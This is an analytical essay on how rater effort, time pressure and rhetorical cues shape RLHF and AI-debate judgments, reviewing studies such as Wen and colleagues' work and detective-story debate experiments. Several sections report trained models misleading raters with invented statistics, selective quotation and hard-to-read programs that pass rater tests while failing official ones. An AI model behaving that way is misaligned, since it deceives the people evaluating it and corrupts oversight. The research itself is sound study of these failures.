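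The disguised questions were pairs for which a reward model predicted the preferred response with the most confidence. In most of the six datasets the researchers examined, the model's most confident predictions matched the human choice more than 90 percent of the time. But the people choosing may have followed a cue. If a reward model has learned to favor references because people like them, it may confidently favor an answer that has references but is wrong. A rater who noticed the error and chose the other answer would then fail the check.

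Scoring raters by their agreement with each other rewards them more directly for following the shared cue. Suppose each of the three raters in the example earns a bonus whenever she agrees with one other rater. A pharmacologist who is always right would earn it 70 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). Someone who always chose the more polished answer without reading either would earn it 78 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7). A larger bonus would make raters want more confidence about what others will choose, and looking at the formatting provides it with little effort.

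Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose paying raters for self-consistency instead of agreement with each other, partly because raters can disagree due to different preferences rather than carelessness. This removes the reason to guess what others think. It should also expose someone who clicks at random, but not someone who always prefers the longer answer, because her choices are consistent.

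### Having to justify a verdict

Another way to raise effort is to make people accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their views to someone else. The experiments on accountability used political opinions and predictions about people, not AI outputs. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their thoughts and opinions on four issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a partner whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and the rest did so afterwards.

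People who knew their partner's views shifted their own towards them. People who did not know those views, and had not yet given an opinion, wrote more complex thoughts that considered several sides of the issue. Those who had already given an opinion mostly thought of reasons to defend it. Asking a rater to explain a verdict after she has submitted it may therefore improve her defence of the verdict but not the verdict itself.

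Raters also have to be warned early that they will be accountable. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock that used evidence from a murder trial, accountability improved people's memory of the evidence and stopped them from giving extra weight to what they read first. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's research, people processed the evidence more openly only if they knew beforehand that they would be accountable.

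More complex thought is not necessarily more accurate, and political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. A 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim is closer to a rater's task because participants predicted how other people had answered a personality test. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that accountable participants made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them.

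But Tetlock and Boettger also found that accountability can make judgment worse. They had 160 students, ten in each version of the experiment, predict such things as the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant details, such as that he played tennis a few times a month. These details pulled predictions towards the average, especially when participants expected to justify themselves. Accountable participants used more of what they read without getting better at telling what was useful. They were not simply avoiding extreme answers, because they also responded more to extra information that was relevant.

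A rater who must justify her choice might likewise read all of a padded answer and let the harmless background weaken the effect of the one sentence that should have decided it. In the studies Johnson and Eagly pooled, people who expected others to learn their opinion did not respond more to the strength of the arguments, which is a further reason for doubt. These people may have protected themselves by giving moderate opinions, but a rater who has to pick one of two answers cannot do that.

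If these results apply to AI raters, an organiser should tell them before they start reading that their verdicts will be reviewed, ask for their reasons before the verdict, and conceal what the reviewer prefers. Concealing the preference is difficult when the rating guidelines favour well-referenced answers. The rater with the two medicines would then know what the reviewer likes and could write "B cites its sources", which is much easier than explaining how the drugs interact.

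## Paid raters with a few minutes per answer: training a model on their approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired skilled raters, paid them more for correct verdicts and gave them a few minutes per answer. The tasks had right answers, so the researchers could measure how often raters approved of a model's output and how often their approval was correct. They compared the same models before and after training that rewarded a stand-in for human approval.

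The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). A model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. A rater, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. A model wrote a program, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Raters could run the program on their own test inputs, but a program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

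The 35 readers came from the freelance site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for instance by always agreeing with the model's arguments.

A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes per verdict, that is $60 an hour for someone who is always right and $30 for someone who is always wrong. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that American contractors who rate answers for Google earn $16 to $21 an hour. So the readers had a reason to be accurate, but just reading the passage at an ordinary speed would have taken about fifteen minutes. In the theories' terms, their motivation was fairly high and their ability was low.

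These raters only tested the models. During training, an automatic reward replaced human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on argued answers to similar questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the replies of two AI systems. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63). The correlation between true correctness and the raters' verdicts was only 0.49.

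### Approval rises and accuracy does not

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. Raters approved more often because they accepted more wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Even before the training they were not far above chance, which suggests they could check little in three minutes.

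The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from errors on harder questions. Each comparison had about a hundred such questions, so each increase could easily be ten points too high or too low. Error rates rose for more than 70 percent of readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result.

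Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the stand-in for approval. Correctness then rose, and wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the stand-in caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But part of the difference on the reading task arose because the reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument, so the arguments were often poor and many raters marked themselves unsure.

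### Cues, unreadable programs and false evidence

Some changes in the answers could work as cues. The trained reading model produced more convincing quotations and statistics, some of them invented. One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because its statistics seemed to support it. If he saw figures and concluded that the writer had done some research, he took the peripheral route.

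Other changes made errors harder to find. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branches, so raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the slips that raters looked for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. These changes lower a rater's ability to evaluate the code, much as technical language did for the jurors in the PCB trial, without giving her a reason to approve it.

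The trained models also produced misleading arguments and evidence. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other; afterwards it kept to one side, quoted selectively and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. A rater who judges a program by running it is on the central route, because she is weighing evidence about its content, but she can still reach the wrong verdict.

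An invented statistic can be a cue for one rater and an argument for another, like the scenery in the cigarette advertisement. Wen and colleagues illustrate these changes with examples but do not estimate how many of the extra errors each one caused. Their results therefore do not show how large the effect of cues was or whether it dominated.

Answer length raises the same difficulty. A long answer may look thorough, which is a cue, but it also takes longer to check, which lowers the rater's ability to evaluate it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether AI outputs of different lengths were correct. Longer outputs necessarily took more time to read, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

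### What the minutes and the confidence ratings can tell

The study gave all raters the same time limit for a given task, so it does not test whether more time would have reduced the effect. A test would give some raters three minutes and others an hour, and show both groups answers from before and after training. If cues or tangled code caused most of the rise in accepted errors, the rise should be smaller with an hour. But extra time would also help raters catch an invented quotation, because they could search the passage for it. A smaller rise would therefore show that time matters, but not that cues were responsible.

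The timing data rule out the explanation that the trained model's polish made readers stop early, because they used the full three minutes both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Raters were not putting in less effort, though they may still have been elaborating less. The three-minute cap would also hide any wish to read for longer.

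Raters' confidence also changed. After training, readers more often accepted a wrong answer with 100 percent confidence, while programmers mostly accepted wrong programs with 75 percent confidence. The readers' pay depended only on whether the verdict was right, so a confident mistake cost them no more than a hesitant one. Their higher stated confidence therefore may not mean that the trained answers lifted them past their sufficiency threshold.

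The programmers' pay scheme distorted their stated confidence more directly. A verdict given with 100 percent confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75 percent earned $4 or $2. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, claiming certainty earns an average of 1 + 8p dollars and claiming 75 percent earns 2 + 2p. Certainty therefore pays more whenever p is above one sixth. Even a rater with no idea could expect $5 by guessing and claiming to be certain, compared with $2 for admitting that she was unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure verdicts, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities. The programmers still often chose 75 percent, which suggests that they had real doubts or had not worked out which choice paid more.

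*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the time available. People with sufficient time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information (F = 23.29, about 6 percent of the variance left unexplained by other factors). Among those with sufficient time, however, people who could consult a language model throughout scored 34.0 percent on trustworthiness, against 44.3 percent for people with no access. Some of the benefit of time on trustworthiness may therefore disappear if people leave the checking to a model. The reported comparison did not vary cues or argument strength, so it bears on ability in general but does not test the predicted shift from cues to arguments.

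### A judge that never saw the passage

The training in the reading task had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument without any of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

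Training therefore rewarded the model for becoming more persuasive but gave it little chance to become more accurate. In a rerun close to the original set-up, Chandna and colleagues found that the model learned to give the same letter, whether A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then used a newer model with room for the whole passage, let it reason before answering, and showed the passage to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

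Wen's team reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they withheld the passage on purpose. They argue that real raters with limited time cannot check a long article either, and that training software commonly cuts texts short. The reply describes hurried raters fairly, but a rater with three minutes can still look up one quotation, which this reward model could not do. The original paper also presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

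The flaw makes the experiment more informative about dual-process theories in one respect. The reward model, acting as judge, had almost no ability to check the facts, and training against it rewarded persuasion. Once the judge and the model could both see the passage, training rewarded correct answers. We would expect this if a judge's ability to check facts determines how closely its approval matches the truth. The evidence is still limited, because Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the model and its judge together, studied only the general reward, and did not repeat the tests with human raters.

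The task-specific reward was trained on verdicts from people who had no time limit, so time pressure doesn't explain its flaws either. The three-minute limit applied only to the raters who later tested the result.

The programming result has a smaller problem of the same kind. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs regardless of what raters liked. The critique does not dispute that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such models and how strong the effect would be.

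*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that an AI assistant made positive claims about features of the options it described more often after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The increase was larger when the assistant had no information about a feature than when it had information that the feature was absent.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied more ordinary training. They followed two openly available models through their usual training stages, including one in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and asked three AI judges whether each answer was right. For one model, they took the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the judges had accepted when shown the answer alone. Seeing the model's explanation as well led the judges to reject 72 percent of these answers before the preference stage and 60 percent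 after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations hid the errors. The model may instead have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving ones that were harder to spot. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same questions.

### When hurried judgments outnumber careful ones

The effect of hurry on training depends on how many of the judgments are hurried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare a correct but plain answer with a wrong but polished one. Careful raters choose the correct answer 80 percent of the time, and hurried raters choose it 35 percent of the time. If h is the hurried share of all judgments, the correct answer's share of the votes is

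0.80 × (1 − h) + 0.35 × h = 0.80 − 0.45h

The correct answer gets more than half the votes only when h is below two thirds. If a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss fits these votes exactly, the correct answer's reward minus the other answer's reward equals the log-odds of the correct answer's vote share.

| Hurried share of judgments | Votes for the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in reward |
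|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| Half | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| Four fifths | 44% | −0.24 |
| All | 35% | −0.62 |

Training favours the polished but wrong answer once more than two thirds of the judgments are hurried. The correct answer has already lost most of its lead when half of them are.

Hurried raters also produce more judgments per hour. If they take one minute per answer and careful raters take five, hurried raters produce two thirds of the judgments by working only two sevenths of the hours, or about 29 percent. An organiser could therefore pay for careful work for more than half the hours and still train the model to prefer polish.

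As with a panel whose members share a cue, collecting more judgments of the same kind does not help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the point to a rater's state while judging, such as stress or strained attention. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a state that stays common among raters and pushes their verdicts the same way can bias the reward model even if the raters judge independently. They do not claim that this has distorted any particular model.

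Training can also turn a modest preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this effect for answers that agree with a user's mistaken premise, and a preference for polished answers could grow in the same way.

The example covers only pairs in which the correct answer is the plainer one. A model that can be both correct and polished will usually score best by being both, so the pressure to sound polished should reduce accuracy most on questions the model finds difficult. Chandna and colleagues' result fits this, since accuracy improved once the model had the means to find the right answer.

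### How long raters have

Published figures on rating time vary widely. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to assess an answer from Google's chatbot Bard. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's account of a later Google rater whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more. Google told the Guardian that these ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. Even if so, hurried ratings could mislead the company about which model is better.

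Raters can be quick even in research studies. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items from each of two datasets, with a median time of 47 or 48 seconds per item. The timings exclude pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they may miss some silent reading. Explaining the reasoning aloud afterwards took about five times as long as the judgment.

Harder material takes longer to rate. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who read difficult queries with two long responses needed 419 seconds to say which response they preferred. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they needed 455 seconds, only 9 percent more. Wen and colleagues had suggested that raters giving this kind of feedback might be harder to mislead. Marking a passage could make a rater look at particular claims, but she might equally mark a false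 sentence as one she likes. The timing figures show that marking passages adds little time, not whether it catches more errors.

We don't know what share of the judgments in real training data raters made in a hurry. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Many new teams avoid the expense of human feedback by using feedback from AI systems, so the question for them is about fast AI judges rather than hurried raters.

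### Better questions and better information

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting human feedback is partly survey research and should meet that field's standards. By those standards, they find current practice weak on whether the questions measure what they are supposed to, whom the raters represent, and how organisers combine and interpret the answers. They also treat feedback collection as a form of content moderation, because raters are told in advance what counts as good behaviour. This makes a cue effect harder to diagnose. If raters are instructed to reward references, those who favour answers with references may be following instructions rather than taking a shortcut, and only someone who has seen the guidelines can tell. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that developers disclose too little for that kind of scrutiny.

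Survey researchers also know that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this to raters and recommend checking whether the same person gives the same answer when the wording, order or day changes. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. There was no answer key, so the new majorities may not be better, but verdicts that depend this much on which raters remain are a weak basis for training. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that survey responses shift dramatically when people can say they don't know. A rater with three minutes and a long passage may often need that option, but the programmers' pay scheme in Wen's study made it less profitable than guessing.

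Another approach is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained shopping assistants on feedback that an AI evaluator gave either straight after a conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the customer's new television had the resolution he needed. The assistant can persuade a customer to expect a good outcome, but it can't change the television's features by doing so.

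In a test, 200 people rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, with averages of 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained with immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback assistant but was nearly unchanged, at 3.71, for the hindsight assistant. Of the buyers who used the immediate-feedback assistant, 64 percent regretted their purchase, compared with 23 percent of those who used the hindsight assistant. Liang and colleagues report very small p-values, but the test used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, so those values may understate how much the results vary across products.

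The immediate ratings failed here because the customers could not see the products' features, and a longer look at the conversation would not have revealed them. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that adding the results of an outside fact-check helped judges find errors, but changing an explanation's style or matching its tone to the model's real confidence did not. Both findings suggest that when raters lack the facts, an organiser gains more by supplying those facts than by giving raters more time or making the answers less polished.

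With hindsight, the rater judging the answers about the two medicines would learn what happened to a patient who followed each answer. She could learn this from a simulation only if it already modeled the drugs' interaction correctly. If it did not, its mistakes would mislead her too, although the system that wrote the answers could not influence those mistakes.

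## Paid readers judging AI debates: planted rhetoric and corrected beliefs

A rater who lacks the facts might get them from an opposing debater. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that a judge who changes her mind once someone shows her a mistake should do better with a debate than alone, but that one who accepts whatever suits her biases could do worse, because a debater trained to win will learn to appeal to those biases. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. They call this only an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above the threshold.

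They proposed to find out by having people play the debaters instead of waiting for AI systems that could argue in ordinary language. An early prototype was a game about a picture of a cat or a dog. Two players see the picture, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles the players draw and, at the end, one pixel from each player. In informal play the honest player usually won, because he could press the liar about ever smaller regions until a single pixel exposed the lie. In dual-process terms, the game raises the judge's ability to evaluate the players' claims by reducing how much she has to check.

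AI systems can now hold such debates, but researchers still study the human side, as in *AI alignment is a human problem* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal, Irving and colleagues. In two studies from October 2026, paid readers judged debates between AI systems. One study planted persuasive techniques in the debates, and the other measured whether a debate corrected readers' existing beliefs.

### Detective debates with planted rhetoric

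Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed, where guests can see it on their way to the bathroom, and it disappears. One AI debater accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. The other accuses an innocent colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Each debater speaks three times, to recount the facts, accuse its suspect and answer the other side. The debaters may interpret the story's facts but not invent any.

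The researchers wrote one plain debate per story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques. The anchoring versions keep returning to a single fact from the opening. The fallacy versions contain faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma. The jargon versions put ordinary facts into legal or forensic language, and the verbose versions make the case longer. The researchers gave each technique to the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others. In total, there were 64 altered debates and four plain ones.

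Each of the 369 readers judged one debate. The planted rhetorical techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This estimate is half the modelled difference between planting the techniques on one side and planting them on the other. The published counts imply that readers identified the culprit about 60 percent of the time when the correct side used the rhetoric and about 43 percent when the wrong side did. The 72 readers who judged debates without planted rhetoric were right 51 percent of the time.

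No technique had a significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but each is based on about 75 readers and has an interval more than 20 points wide. They are too imprecise to rank the techniques or rule out that one of them had no effect.

Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model close to the formula given earlier, but without the argument term. It has a constant, which favours whichever side spoke first, and a term for the rhetoric, estimated at 0.37 on the logit scale. Estimating an argument term would have required debates in which the strength of the arguments varied. The researchers kept a debate only if a model judge gave both sides at least 27 points out of 30 for quality, so even the wrong side argued competently. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric mattered, but not whether it mattered more than the arguments.

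The 8.6 points are not purely a cue effect either, because the verbose versions added a second reason with its own facts, and a reader who preferred them may have been weighing arguments. Chaiken's comparison of two arguments with six had the same ambiguity. A reader who checked the logic should have counted the fallacies against the side that used them. The estimate instead favored that side, although its interval, from about −4 to 18, is also consistent with a small penalty. Like the Nijmegen students who overlooked flawed evidence for an exam, these readers may have considered the argument and missed what was wrong with it. Of the four, jargon is most clearly a cue, and its estimated effect was 7.2 points.

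Six language models judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept a debate only if at least one model shifted towards the rhetoric and none shifted away. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and a random sample of jargon might have a smaller effect. Training selects rhetoric in a similar way, though, because a debater learns to repeat whatever wins. A debater trained against human judges could find techniques that work better on people than these did.

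The researchers wrote the opposing side's speeches for the plain version of each debate and used them unchanged in the other versions. The opponent therefore answered the accusation but could not object to a fallacy or put the jargon into plain words, although pointing out such things is much of an opponent's job. An opponent who could reply to the rhetoric might have reduced its effect, since the mock jurors in Salerno and colleagues' experiment made use of flaws that a lawyer pointed out.

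### Paid to be right, but unable to check

These readers had a small financial incentive to be accurate. They earned $4.50 for a task expected to take 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. Raising their chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent would earn them ten cents more on average, the same as 20 seconds of work at the base rate.

The readers could also take as long as they wanted. Each new speech became available only after a countdown based on 600 words a minute, totaling between 61 and 83 seconds for a whole debate. Most people read much more slowly than that, so the countdown did more to prevent clicking through than to ensure careful reading. The researchers then dropped 29 people who had read faster than 400 words a minute and two who could not say what the story was about. If careless readers rely more on cues, as both theories predict, dropping them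 would have made the measured effect smaller.

The readers saw only the debate, not the story, so they could not check whether a debater had left out a clue that cleared its suspect. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that such readers will rely on cues. The result is consistent with that theory but does not test it, because the researchers did not vary pay, time or access to the story. Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process model could explain the result just as easily.

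The paper's appendix gives a rough idea of how much the missing story mattered. Visitors to 5-Minute Mystery, a website that carries the stories, had voted on which suspects were guilty. The first column below shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate. The second shows how often debate readers were right, counting only the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

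| Story | Website visitors with the full story | Debate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 84% | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | 53% | 66% |
| The Missing Briefcase | 58% | 29% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | 86% | 51% |

People with the full story did better on three of the four. The comparison is crude, since the visitors were mystery fans and may have voted on several suspects. The gap may exist because a debate gives a strong case and a weak one the same space and polish. A proper test would be cheap, because the stories take only a few minutes to read. An experimenter could give the story to half the readers, and dual-process theories predict that the rhetoric would sway that half less.

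### Readers who seemed to resist

After giving their verdicts, readers said which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 88 (30 percent) named the side with the planted rhetoric. Those readers had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest (p = .014). Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, but this difference alone doesn't establish that.

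The order of the questions allows another explanation. Someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Suppose that nobody can detect the rhetoric, that 60 of 100 readers choose the side that uses it, and that every reader then names one side as biased, with a 60 percent chance of naming the side they rejected. Then 24 of the 60 who chose the rhetorical side and 24 of the 40 who rejected it will name it as biased. These 48 readers will appear to have spotted the rhetoric, and half of them chose the side that used it. Of the other 52, 36 (69 percent) chose that side. This gap is slightly larger than the real one, even though no reader in the example can detect the rhetoric.

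Other answers suggest that detection was poor. Readers reported some bias in 55 percent of the altered debates and in 49 percent of the plain ones. Being familiar with a technique did not help people resist it. Those who correctly named the biased side were no better at finding the culprit (52 percent against 51). Even detecting the rhetoric might not have helped, because it was given to the debater accusing the real culprit as often as to the other side, so a reader who marked down every debater who used jargon would sometimes mark down the one who was right.

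Attention to physical evidence also seemed to protect readers. Those whose explanations relied on it were right 77 percent of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46 percent for the rest. Most of the difference comes from the story about the stolen necklace, where 29 of the 34 readers who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, readers who cited physical evidence did worse: 63 percent were right, compared with 76 percent of the others. Only three explanations for the two hardest stories relied on physical evidence.

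Even in the necklace story, readers may have chosen a verdict first and a reason afterward. The heel marks were the evidence against Fiona, so readers who had decided she was guilty would naturally mention them, while those who had decided on the colonel would mention his pockets or his trip to the bathroom, which counted as opportunity. To find out whether attention to physical evidence helps, researchers would have to tell some readers to look for it before they judge. Such attention did not appear to protect readers from the rhetoric, since those who cited physical evidence sided with the altered case 69 percent of the time.

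Readers' confidence did not indicate their accuracy, and those who rated theirs at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the altered debates, each extra point of confidence went with about 19 percent higher odds of having chosen the side with the rhetoric (p = .048), possibly because the techniques made a case feel more settled than it was.

### Beliefs before and after a debate

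Carro and colleagues asked people what they believed before and after showing them a debate or a consultancy session, and did not alter anyone's style. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, with ten narrower questions on each. For example, participants chose between two accounts of American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true account, the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and concluded that they were not viable.

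Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, it defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and readers could ask it questions. Readers agreed not to look anything up. Carro and colleagues report 507 people in total, but the groups in their tables add up to 493.

The table shows accuracy and average confidence (out of 100) before and after the debate or consultancy. People in the last two groups later discussed the debate, but these figures come from before that discussion.

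| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 to 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 to 57 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 to 66 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 to 71 |

The headline result is the rise in correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people in that group moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. But the group happened to start lower than any other. The two discussion groups had done the same thing up to that point, so one can pool all three. Of those 324 people, 48 percent were right before the debate and 59 percent afterwards, with 58 changing to the right answer and 25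 to the wrong one. The pooled gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16, and it is very unlikely to be chance in a sample this much larger.

Consultancy changed more minds than debate but did not make readers more accurate. Of its 80 readers, 34 switched answers, 16 to the right one and 18 to the wrong one. That is what would happen if people were persuaded by whichever statement the AI had been given to defend. Consultancy readers' confidence also rose by 16 points, more than in any debate group.

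The evidence that debate helps is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy. As in Chaiken's first experiment, a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. A rough comparison of the changes gives p of about .03 using only the 92 debate readers and about .10 using all 324. There were too few consultancy readers to settle the question. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group, so motivation may have differed too.

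Chaiken's sufficiency principle may explain the contrast. A single fluent expert may make a reader confident enough to stop weighing the arguments, while an opponent who contradicts the expert may make her examine them again. The smaller rise in confidence after a debate is consistent with this. A simpler explanation is that readers always saw the case for the true statement in debates, but only sometimes in consultancies. Carro and colleagues did not ask people to list their thoughts, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

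The readers may also have found the truth through a cue. Modern language models learn to be truthful during training, and Carro and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the debater defending the false statement sounded less sure or wrote less convincingly, a reader could have chosen correctly without weighing the arguments. Irving and Askell had warned about such cues, because a more practised liar might not show them.

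### What votes and discussion added

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three after the experiment, grouping people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. Weighting each vote by confidence gave the best final result, 65.3 percent, but that was only two more groups than simple majority voting got right.

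The 19-point gain overstates how much the debate helped each person, since these 216 people gained an average of 13 points individually. Voting magnified the change because their average accuracy rose from below 50 percent to above it. When most members of a group had started with a false view of the general topic, the accuracy of the group's vote rose from 19 to 42 percent, still below chance.

When people talked to each other for up to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose by another five points.

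High confidence did go with accuracy after these debates. Accuracy was 61 percent across all verdicts and 74 percent among those given with at least 75 percent confidence. In the detective debates, even the most confident readers did no better than chance. The difference may be that readers of these debates could draw on prior knowledge, which they didn't have about who took a fictional necklace. Someone who remembers Concorde, for example, has good reason to be confident that supersonic airliners existed.

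### Model judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates, choosing models weaker than the debater. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent (p = .044), Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 (p = .068), and three others barely changed or rose slightly. Three small open models all became less accurate, partly because they favoured the argument they read first. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72 to 48 percent.

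The five larger models still finished far above the human readers, at between 79 and 96 percent. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

To give the models something to correct, the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold the false general view and half the true one. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward its assigned view. Its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false view and rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself somewhat, and its accuracy with the false view rose from 4 to 20 percent. The wrong answers that persisted look like the biased reading Chaiken's model describes, but the models may have been following instructions. The researchers had told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave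 strong enough reasons, and a model that kept its wrong answer may have given more weight to the first instruction.

Models on a panel tended to move toward the majority's answer. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, 25 percent of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. People who follow the rule that consensus implies correctness would behave the same way, although a copy might also switch because the others gave it good reasons. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent during discussion. These judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

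For the models told what to believe, confidence depended more on whether an answer matched the assigned view than on whether it was right. Weighting votes by confidence may have helped slightly with people, but with these models it could give extra weight to an error they share.

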